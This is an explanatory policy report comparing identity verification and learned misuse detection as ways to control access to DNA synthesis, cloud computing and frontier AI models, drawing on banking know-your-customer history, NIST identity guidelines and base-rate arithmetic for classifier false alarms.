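# Verifying Customers or Detecting Misuse: Controlling Access to DNA Synthesis, Cloud Computing and Frontier AI Models

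## What is being controlled, and the two ways of controlling it

Some services that honest people buy every day would also help someone planning serious harm. Three of them matter more as artificial intelligence improves: made-to-order DNA, cloud computing, and access to the strongest AI models. The companies that sell them, and lately governments, want to keep them open to scientists, firms and students while turning away the rare customer with a dangerous purpose. Nearly every method they use works in one of two ways. The seller can check what customers claim about themselves against a record that someone else keeps, such as a company register, or run software over customers' requests and behavior and stop whatever resembles misuse.

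### Three services and their sellers

A DNA synthesis company receives a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, builds the molecule and posts it to the customer. Laboratories depend on this for vaccines, diagnostic tests and cancer treatments. It is also dangerous, because viruses are little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell. When microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, the work cost $300,000. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the price of the same material today at under $1,000. AI lets more people make use of a DNA order and increases the number of things worth ordering. Christine Wormuth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, writes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions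 about highly technical laboratory work. Researchers have also used Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, to design working viruses that infect bacteria, some of them different enough from anything known to count as new species.

Advice and designs can be shared freely, but someone has to make the DNA itself. IFP and its partners compared more than 200 other points where a defender might intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and rated none of them as promising as synthetic DNA. IFP campaigns for mandatory screening, so its ranking deserves some caution, but its reasons are concrete. Almost every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and hardly anyone can make gene-length pieces at home. About 200 companies sell these pieces, and roughly 70% of those companies are in the United States, China and the European Union. Each order also gives the company both the buyer's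 identity and the exact sequence they want, which a pipette order does not. Screening is still voluntary for most of these companies. A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 makes screening a condition of sale to buyers with federal research money, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it leaves out all other buyers.

Cloud providers own data centres full of specialised AI chips and rent them out by the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023. Few developers can afford to build their own data centres. An attacker who rents enough chips can train a model with hazardous abilities that no responsible developer would release. The provider is a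 practical place to intervene because it can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, which a seller cannot do with a sold one. Because it bills by the chip-hour, it also knows how much computing each customer has used without looking at their files. However, Egan and Heim concede that some models that already raise chemical and biological concerns needed little computing to train, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the authorities with reports.

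The third seller is the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The risk lies in what the model can explain, troubleshoot or design for a customer. Every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can read it, decline it, or close the account it came from. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone can then run a private copy. The control also weakens over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an issue brief from an association of leading developers, warns that capabilities spread as models get cheaper, and that one company's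 safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally able models without any.

These controls apply at different stages of the same possible misuse. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain DNA, and someone whom the developers refuse might try to rent chips and train or run a model without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's main argument for layering controls is that several imperfect barriers can add up to a good one if they fail independently. But if all three sellers rely on the same kind of identity document, one good forgery may get past all of them.

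### Checking a claim, scoring a pattern

**Authoritative verification** means checking a customer's claim against a record kept by a body with authority to know, such as a passport office, a company register or a university. The customer might claim to be a particular person, to represent a registered company or to work in a certain laboratory. The seller or a contractor consults the record or asks the institution, compares the answer with the claim, and keeps a note of the result. In one version, institutional vouching, a recognised organisation confirms its member's identity and purpose and takes responsibility for both. The method's strength is that the customer does not control the record. However, the record may be out of date, or it may accurately describe a company that was founded last month as a front.

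**Learned detection** means software trained on data that scores requests or behaviour for likely misuse. Engineers collect examples of harmful and harmless use, train a model to tell them apart, and choose a score above which the system blocks the request, delays it or passes it to a human reviewer. A content classifier scores a single request or output, whoever sent it. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a customer's own history or from that of similar customers, so it can detect someone who gathers dangerous information piece by piece without ever sending an alarming request. DNA sequence screening resembles a content classifier because it examines the order and not the customer, but it usually works by comparing the order with a list of dangerous sequences, which requires no training.

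Authoritative verification tests a claim about a person or organisation, while learned detection tests for a pattern in what they ask or do. Neither observes intent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once built a synthetic Ebola virus to find out faster whether treatments in use would work. Software given only the sequence could not have told that order from a terrorist's, but a check on the customer would have shown the difference in minutes. Customer checks can also fail, because a scientist with a genuine post at a genuine university could pass every check and still mean harm. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that vetting laboratory staff may not reliably predict what they will later decide to do.

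### What banks learned first

Banks combined the two methods long before anyone sold access to an AI model. The phrase "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking and refers to a seller's duty or practice of establishing who a customer is before serving them. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. In 1977 Swiss banks adopted a code of conduct that, according to the Swiss Bankers Association's *Combating money laundering*, obliges them to identify both the contracting party and the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The Basel Committee's *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system* (1988), a statement of principles without legal force, encouraged banks everywhere to identify their customers properly and to discourage transactions that do not appear legitimate.

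Monitoring came into US rules in April 1996, when banks had to start reporting suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) explains that these included any payment that was out of character for the particular customer and for which the bank could find no reasonable explanation, which made anomaly detection a legal duty. In December 1998 the regulators went further and proposed that every bank adopt formal procedures for spotting unusual transactions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies involved, received 254,394 comments, most of them strongly opposed. Small banks objected to the cost, and the public to the loss of privacy. The regulators withdrew the plan in March 1999. In a statement published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another of the agencies, they listed public concern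 over privacy first among their reasons.

Most of the substance took effect anyway, partly through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, lists four duties for banks today. They must verify who their customers are, and verify who owns or controls any company that opens an account, including anyone with a stake of 25% or more. They must also understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor transactions and report suspicious ones.

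Egan and Heim took this regime as the model for cloud computing, and its record is mixed. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports rose sharply. Evasion rose too, as customers began splitting deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Compliance is also expensive, with one industry estimate putting the 2022 cost at $40.7 billion in the United States alone.

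A bank can make mistakes both when it checks customers' identities and when it monitors their accounts. If it refuses a nurse an account because her passport carries her maiden name and her payslip her married name, that is a false positive, an honest customer or request wrongly flagged or refused. If it gives an account to a thief with a stolen passport, that is a false negative, a harmful customer or request wrongly let through. Suppose the nurse does get an account, and each month her wages come in and go out again on rent and food. When $30,000 arrives from abroad, the monitoring software freezes the account. The money is an inheritance, so this is another false positive. Meanwhile, the thief moves modest sums that look like wages, and the software doesn't flag them, which is another false negative.

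If the bank sets the software to flag smaller irregularities, it will catch more thieves but also freeze more nurses' accounts. Asking for more documents at the counter has much the same effect. No setting eliminates both missed thieves and false alarms, and because honest customers vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches.

### Who you are and why you want it

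The bank's duties also separate two checks that people tend to confuse because both are called "verification". Identity proofing establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. A legitimacy check establishes that an identified customer has a lawful and plausible reason for the request, which a passport cannot show.

A check on a DNA customer is not worth much if it only confirms who they are. IFP's staff once had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office, and nobody asked them anything. Even if all their names were genuine, the company would have had no idea why a think tank wanted it. US health department guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises, asks suppliers to verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.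 In practice a reviewer looks at publications, institutional affiliation and sanctions lists. This work makes checks costly for small companies, much more than screening sequences does.

Cloud providers can verify a customer's identity much more easily than its purpose. Egan and Heim expect large customers to have their incorporation papers and ownership details ready, since their banks already demand them. Confirming what the chips are for is harder because providers promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the customer declare its business and intended workloads, and that the provider or an accredited auditor compare the declaration with official records. This would flag a bakery that wants ten thousand AI chips but not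 a shell company with a well-chosen description of its business, so the proposal treats the comparison as one layer of enforcement and not as the main defence against determined adversaries.

Among model developers, misuse detection was established before customer verification. In July 2025, the safety framework of every Frontier Model Forum member included automated monitoring of requests and outputs, while the Forum still classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed. Checking that a user is legitimate is harder than checking identity. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of which biology questions AI models refuse, recommends opening some sensitive material only to verified scientists under institutional oversight. The obstacles it lists are users who share their credentials, institutions that supervise unevenly, impostors, and the difficulty of verifying intent as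 well as identity.

Conversely, a retired biologist or an independent security researcher may have an excellent reason for a request but no institution to confirm it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that identity checks may shut out legitimate users who wish to stay anonymous. A seller who demands an employer's letter will wrongly exclude some of these legitimate customers.

### Four tests

Whether a seller should rely on authoritative verification, learned detection or some mixture depends on how each performs on four tests.

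*Evasion* is how likely a determined bad customer is to get through, and how much effort that takes. Structuring has a counterpart in all three services, since a DNA order, a training run or a line of questioning can be split into parts that look harmless on their own.

*Burden on honest users* covers refusals, delays, fees and paperwork. It is easy to underestimate because scientists who give up on a tool rarely complain. It also affects safety, because the researchers most likely to trigger alarms about pathogens include those who work on vaccines against them.

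*Privacy* concerns what information the seller must collect and how long it keeps it. Verification requires documents about the person, while detection requires the content of their requests or a history of their behaviour, which may be a company's most valuable secret. The American public's reaction in 1999 concerned bank records, but a log of everything someone has asked an AI model can be much more intimate.

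*Resistance to cheap false identities* is a separate test because false identities weaken both approaches in different ways. If an attacker can buy stolen credentials, register shell companies or invent a customer (a synthetic identity), verification may approve somebody who does not exist. Detection becomes less effective because closing a suspicious account achieves little if the attacker has fifty more, and a new account has no history to compare its behaviour against.

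## How a customer is checked against official and institutional records

Suppose an engineer wants to rent several hundred AI chips from a cloud provider for the small company she works for, and the provider has never dealt with her or the company. The provider needs to know whether the name she gave belongs to a real person, whether she is that person, who controls the company, and whether the law forbids the rental. Government offices and her employer hold most of this information.

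*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed procedure for checking a person's identity and explains how to grade the results. It is part of the fourth revision of SP 800-63, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed in July 2025. NIST writes technical standards for federal agencies, and private companies may follow this one voluntarily. Its main examples are government services and banking, but according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the institute is exploring whether the same principles could help DNA suppliers verify their customers.

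### From a claimed name to a known person

The provider asks the engineer for her name, date of birth, address and at least one number from a government record, such as a passport or driver's licence number. In the first step, *resolution*, it uses these details to narrow the claimed identity to exactly one person. A passport number, for example, distinguishes customers who share a name and birthday.

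The second step is *validation*. The provider examines the applicant's documents for signs of forgery, then checks that the details in them are true. It can compare the details with an authoritative source, meaning the office that issued the document or a service with direct access to that office's records. It can also use a credible source, such as a credit bureau, which holds data obtained indirectly from the issuing office. The provider must also confirm that the applicant is not recorded as dead, because fraudsters sometimes use dead people's identities.

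The third step, *verification* in a narrow sense, checks that the documents belong to the person presenting them. An employee or a face-matching program compares the customer's face with the portrait on her licence. She can instead enter a code that the provider posts to her address on record, or log in to a bank account that she has offered as evidence. Temoshok and colleagues forbid providers to rely at this step on quiz questions about details such as old addresses, which anyone with leaked data could answer. When she passes, the provider sends a notice to an address it has validated, with instructions for any recipient who did not apply. A victim of identity theft may first learn of the theft from this notice.

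The guidelines grade evidence by how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how well a provider can test it. A bank account, a phone account or a student card counts as fair evidence, and a driver's licence as strong. A US passport is superior if the provider checks the digital signature in its chip, and otherwise counts at most as strong. Three identity assurance levels (IALs) set how much evidence the provider must ask for:

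| Level | Evidence | Setting | Threats it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Online or in person | Mass automated sign-ups, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Online or in person | Also basic forgeries, stolen documents and simple trickery |
| IAL3 | As IAL2, and the provider keeps a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | In person with a trained agent, or at the provider's own kiosk with the agent on video | Also advanced forgeries, and customers who later deny having enrolled |

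Even at the highest level, identity checks prove only who the engineer is. Temoshok and colleagues do not cover whether someone is suitable for a service, so the seller has to add further steps. The seller checks her and her employer against sanctions and exclusion lists, in which governments name people and organisations that companies may not supply, or may supply only with a licence. Her date of birth helps because an innocent customer can easily share a name with someone on a list. The seller then confirms her affiliation, either by asking the employer or by having her log in through the employer's system, which returns a signed confirmation.

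Finally, the provider has to verify a customer's identity again later, and the guidelines let it decide when. They require it to suspend or close an account when, for example, it learns that the holder has died, that someone else has taken over the account, or that the holder has broken the rules. They don't list a change of employer, so a seller that granted access because of someone's job has to find out for itself when the job ends.

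### What a pass proves

Sellers differ in the evidence they accept, and a pass means something different for each kind.

A photograph of a document is easy to collect, but on its own it shows only that somebody had an image that looked like a genuine document. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues allow document-scanning software to accept up to one in ten forgeries and reject up to one in ten genuine documents. The limits for face matching are stricter: it may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100. At those limits, if 1,000 honest customers applied, the scanner would turn away 100 and the face matcher another nine, so about one in nine would need a second attempt or a human reviewer. A good product should do better. Forgers can also use generative AI now, and the guidelines treat all remote identity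 proofing as vulnerable to some degree to faked images and video. At every assurance level, the provider must therefore also check the details against an authoritative or credible source, or against the issuer's digital signature.

A query to the issuing authority confirms that a record exists and matches the customer's details. An invented licence number fails, even if the image of the card is convincing. But a thief who has copied a real licence will pass because the details are true, so the provider still has to check that the customer is the licence's owner. The query also depends on how complete the source is. Temoshok and colleagues warn that if a credible source cannot confirm data from one mobile phone operator, honest people across whole regions may fail the check.

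A cryptographically signed credential, such as the chip in a passport, carries a digital signature that only someone with the issuer's secret key can produce. The provider checks the signature with a key that the issuer has made public, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one letter. A pass therefore proves that the issuer signed exactly this information. The provider doesn't need to contact the issuer for this check, but it may miss a later cancellation unless it looks for one. The signature also doesn't show who is holding the credential. A smart card can require a PIN, but a passport can't, so the provider still has to compare the customer's face with the passport photo.

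In institutional vouching, someone makes a statement specifically for the check. The guidelines include a modest version, in which an "applicant reference" vouches for a person who lacks documents. The reference must pass an identity check at the same level or higher. The provider records the reference's part in the check and explains the legal consequences to them. A university that vouches for a researcher's access to a dangerous service goes further, because it confirms her post and purpose as well as her name. Temoshok and colleagues do not cover this use, since they exclude statements about eligibility for a status or benefit.

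Vouching proves that an institution was willing to put its name to a customer's claim. This can be more useful than a passport, because her colleagues know what she is working on and the passport office does not. Its value depends on how carefully the institution checked, which the seller can rarely see. The grades of evidence reflect a similar problem, since student and company cards rank below a driver's licence as proof of identity even though they, unlike the licence, show where somebody studies or works.

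### Companies and the people behind them

The guidelines do not help the provider check the engineer's employer, because they cover only people. That check usually starts with the company register, whose quality varies. In the United Kingdom, the government agency Companies House runs the register and began requiring directors to verify their identity on 18 November 2025. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies had complied a year later. The process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for the people who control companies. The register is now more accurate, but earlier checks against it may have relied on those errors.

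A list of directors does not necessarily show who controls a company, so the law in many places also requires the beneficial owner to be identified. In Britain this is called a "person with significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) applies the term to anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions without formally owning anything. One of its examples is a relative who no longer runs the family firm but still approves the major financial decisions.

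Influence over a company is harder to detect than share ownership. If five partners each hold 20%, none of them crosses the threshold. If one of them tells the others how to vote, she controls the company, but the register will show this only if someone reports it. Identity verification does not solve this problem. ACCA's *Companies House identity verification* (2025), a guide from an accountants' professional body, explains that the process answers one question: "Is this person who they say they are?" A front company's director can pass this check with a genuine passport while taking instructions from somebody else.

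The British duty also started with gaps. *Company directors to provide identity verification from November* (Miller, 2025) noted that the government had postponed the requirements for companies that serve as directors of other companies, and for the officers of companies that control others. A new company can exist for 14 days before its controllers must verify their identities.

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, required many companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. Supporters argued that this would help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. A rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 permanently exempts US companies and US persons, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates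 BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. FinCEN will also delete what they had already reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the old requirement a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and maintains that ending it does not compromise national security, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A seller who wants to know who owns or controls a domestic company depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

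Ownership matters for sanctions and exclusion lists too. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that exporters may supply only under special restrictions. A seller who only compares names would clear an unlisted subsidiary even if a listed company owned all of it. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed ones. The responsible agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), adds the listed owners' shares together, so a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another would be covered. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year*, a law firm's briefing, describes the aim as closing a loophole and matching the Treasury's 50% rule for sanctions.

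The bureau suspended the rule that November, after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was to end on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*. Even when in force, the rule helps only sellers who can find out who owns a customer. Lists are also limited to the people and organisations that governments already know about, so someone planning a first offence will not be on any of them.

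### Limits that remain when the check works

All these checks compare the customer with an existing record, which may be out of date. An honest customer may fail because her licence shows her old address, while a researcher whom a university dismissed last week may still pass. Temoshok and colleagues recommend referring honest customers who fail to a trusted referee, a trained person who can examine other evidence of a recent move or change of name and decide the case. The seller will learn of the researcher's dismissal only if the university reports it or the seller asks again.

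Other honest people have no suitable record. About 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, lack official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The number was above one billion in 2017. Many of them are children whose births nobody registered, and who are not potential customers for DNA or computing power. Among adults in low- and middle-income countries, 95% now have some form of ID, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*.

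For online sellers, the larger gap is in records they can check remotely. According to World Bank slides on the website of ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, more than 2.8 billion people, 1.8 billion of them adults, have no access to an online digital ID. Even in rich countries, some people with an ID fail the checks because they have no bank account, a thin credit history or a past identity theft on file. A seller can admit such people through referees and references. Temoshok and colleagues accept that this adds some risk, and suggest limiting what these accounts can do or monitoring them more closely.

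Even perfect records would not rule out misuse by a properly verified customer. An engineer may pass the checks honestly and later sell her access or give in to a threat.

Defenders of verification reply that it makes misuse attributable, and therefore punishable. Temoshok and colleagues give accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing how much water a dam releases, as one reason to check identities. An operator who knows that the log records her name has a reason not to cause a flood. Verification also helps a seller enforce a ban, because the seller can compare a new applicant's face with those of everyone already enrolled. The guidelines allow at most one false match per 1,000 searches and require a human to review any match before the seller refuses the applicant.

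This argument is good when customers have careers, licences or businesses to lose, and when a court can trace the harm and a company can repair it. There is less evidence that it works in practice. In September 2026 the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first British prosecutions under the new identity rules, but these concerned directors who had not completed the check. They do not show that people who pass verification behave better afterwards.

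The argument fails for an attacker who expects to die or does not mind being caught, and a conviction cannot undo the release of a pathogen. If the attacker used a stolen identity, investigators will first be led to the person it was stolen from. Attribution also requires the seller to have kept a record of what each customer did, and someone to notice that something has gone wrong.

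## How learned detection works, and why rare misuse makes false alarms common

People cannot read millions of requests a day, so sellers who want to notice misuse have software screen them first. The software has to examine every request because nobody knows in advance which ones are harmful. Since nearly all requests are honest, a detector's usefulness depends more on how rarely it flags honest customers than on how many attackers it recognises.

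### From a request to a decision

An AI developer that wants to keep its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon can train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless requests. Experts label the examples, and engineers write some of the harmful ones because real ones are scarce. The trained classifier gives each new request a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and a high score means the request resembles the harmful examples more than the harmless ones.

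The engineers also choose a threshold, and the system flags every request that scores above it. A reviewer may then read the flagged request alongside the customer's earlier ones and judge whether it is dangerous. Based on that judgment, the developer dismisses the alarm, warns the customer, closes the account or calls the police. If the customer is waiting for a reply, there is no time to review the request first, so the system may refuse it immediately and the reviewer checks for mistakes afterwards.

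The developer faces the same trade-off as a bank that monitors accounts. With a threshold of 0.9, an attacker who words a question carefully may get through, while at 0.5 the system may also stop a student revising for a microbiology exam. Flagging everything would catch every attacker but also stop every legitimate user. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 article on detecting break-ins to computer systems, compares this to calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training data can reduce both.

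### What the software needs to have seen before

A content classifier needs examples of misuse to learn from. It works on a customer's first message, but it is most reliable when the misuse resembles examples in its training data. Axelsson describes a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, of detectors that looked for known patterns of attack. Detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that the detectors' designers had not prepared for. A modern classifier handles new wording better than those fixed patterns did, but it still depends on somebody having thought of the danger.

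Anomaly detection on a single account needs a history of normal activity by that customer or similar ones, but no examples of misuse. It can therefore flag kinds of abuse that nobody had imagined, and it is the natural way to spot a thief who has taken over an honest customer's account. However, a laboratory starting a new project may look much like one whose password has been stolen. Axelsson also warns that an attacker can gradually train such a system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

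Other methods link accounts, for example through shared payment details or money moving between them. They need data on many accounts, which a single company may not have. *Project Hertha*, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England, tested whether the operator of a payment system could use its wider data to help individual banks find illicit accounts. With that help, banks found 12% more of them and did 26% better on unfamiliar patterns, according to Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real-time payment fraud*. The Bank of England called the approach just one piece of the puzzle. It depends on labelled training data, and BIS adds that banks would have to keep reporting what happened to the accounts the model flagged.

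### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Three quantities determine how far a seller can trust a flag. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all requests that are harmful. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful requests that the system flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, follows from them:

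precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction counts the correct flags, and the bottom counts all flags, correct and mistaken.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, the classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewers spend more than 800 hours to find nine or ten harmful requests.

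Cutting the false-positive rate helps, but it has to fall a very long way:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. A classifier that caught all 10 harmful requests, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would still be right in only about one of every 1,000 flags. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide to a classifier's usefulness, because a program that never flagged anything would catch no misuse yet handle 99.999% of requests correctly, compared with 99% for the classifier in the example.

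In practice the seller doesn't know the base rate either. If there were 100 harmful requests in the million, precision at a 1% false-positive rate would rise to nearly 1%. If there were none, the developer would receive 10,000 flags, only nine or ten fewer than before. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about the number of attackers by counting alarms.

The same problem affects how engineers read a classifier's score. Suppose they trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and nine out of ten requests that scored 0.9 in that mixture were harmful. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful in real traffic, only about one in 11,000 requests that score 0.9 there would be harmful.

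### Two warnings from computer security

Axelsson made this argument about a small office network with a few dozen users. He assumed that its computers recorded 1,000,000 log entries a day and suffered two break-ins, each of which left traces in ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them harmful. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught a more realistic 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, the share would be 58%. If it raised 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them.

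He took studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to suggest that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. A reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss a genuine one too, so low precision can also reduce the number of attackers caught.

Axelsson then compared his target with published tests. The anomaly detectors produced at least ten times as many false alarms as the target allowed, while some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to it. He admitted that his base rate was a guess, that no one had studied how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, and that an intruder who stays for weeks leaves far more traces than his model assumed. He also stressed that nobody had proved that detectors could not meet the target.

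In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many learned intrusion detectors while hardly any network operators used one. They argued that machine learning works best in a closed world, where the training examples cover every kind of case the software will meet. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been trained on thousands of each. An intrusion detector trained on normal traffic has to recognise attacks it has never seen, and it can only flag traffic as unfamiliar. Much unfamiliar traffic is harmless, because networks vary enormously from one day to the next.

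Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that errors do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may be a disaster. Analysts also need to know what an alarm means, and they can't decide what to do if all they know is that something is "unusual". Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to pick a narrow, well-defined threat and to understand exactly what the detector responds to. A classifier trained to recognise questions about making a particular class of pathogen fits this advice better than software that looks for odd behaviour in general.

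Today's classifiers handle unfamiliar wording much better than anything available in 2010, which weakens the closed-world objection for content classifiers. But the formula still applies, and some developers' safeguards may or may not reach the false-positive rates it requires.

### What happened in banks

Banks have the longest experience of searching for rare crimes among mostly honest activity. Much of their software still applies fixed rules, such as an alert for every large cash deposit, so their record is better evidence about detecting rare events than about how well learned software performs.

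Reliable numbers on the alerts themselves are hard to find. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) cites second-hand statistics that an average of 95% of automatic alerts are false positives and that most suspicious activity goes undetected. When FinCEN, the US regulator, last estimated the cost of suspicious activity reports, it left out the work of reviewing alerts because it lacked sufficient information, according to *FinCEN's Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

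Official figures begin at the next stage, when a bank sends a report to the authorities. The Dutch agency that handles these reports was notified of more than 3 million unusual transactions in 2025 and declared 92,043 of them suspicious, about 3%, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). That percentage understates the banks' accuracy, because fixed rules triggered 60% of the reports. A credit card payment above €15,000, for instance, was reported because of its size, and nobody had claimed that it was criminal.

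According to the agency's breakdown, roughly 7% of the transactions that companies reported out of suspicion ended up on the suspicious list, compared with less than 1% of those that a fixed rule picked out. Human judgement improved the result about tenfold, but more than nine in ten of the reports based on suspicion still led no further. More than half of the transactions on the list (47,047) concerned people whom investigators already suspected, and the agency found these by comparing its reports with a list of suspects.

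Germany's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports in 2025 and passed on 67,024 analyses, according to *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the legal blog PayTechLaw. Prosecutors sent back 41,743 replies that year. In about 96% of them, prosecutors said they had dropped the case, and only 1,669 involved a judgment, an indictment or a similar step. The unit argues that a report can be useful even if prosecutors drop the case, because investigators often use the information to pursue the underlying crime, such as fraud. PayTechLaw replies that the unit publishes no solid data on how often this happens.

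FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that US banks and other companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Of the criminal investigations that the IRS, the tax authority, opened that year, 11.7% began with a filing from a bank or similar business. Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) estimates that suspicious activity reports started around 275 IRS investigations. It was published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting law. The total in the title includes 21.5 million routine reports of cash transactions, which makes the ratio look worse than it should. Counting only suspicious activity reports, the estimate still comes to about one investigation for every 17,000 reports. But the IRS is only one of many agencies that use the reports, and the FBI has not published how many of its investigations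 began with one.

None of these ratios is the detectors' true precision. Measuring that requires knowing which reports were right, and the US Government Accountability Office found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that US law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which of their reports were useful. This is a particular problem for learned detection, because software cannot learn from its mistakes if it never receives the right answers.

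Learned software has done better than fixed rules in some trials. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, describes a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows how many cases a model can miss when its threshold is very high. The researchers used a standard set of artificial transactions, of which 0.1% were laundering. Their best model raised only 72 alerts, and 64 were correct, a precision of 89%. Its false-positive rate was below the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson had asked for. But the alert rate implies that the data held about 1.4 million transactions, including about 1,400 cases of laundering, so the model missed about 95% of them. Adding scores from anomaly detection removed two false alarms but also five correct alerts.

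### When low precision is acceptable

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful if acting on it does little harm to honest customers. In the million-request example, the classifier raises about 1,050 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. If every flagged customer had to spend one minute explaining a request, honest customers would lose a total of about 17 hours for each harmful request caught. That loss is small if the explanation prevents a deliberate epidemic. If the developer instead closed every flagged account, more than a thousand honest people would lose access for each attacker caught.

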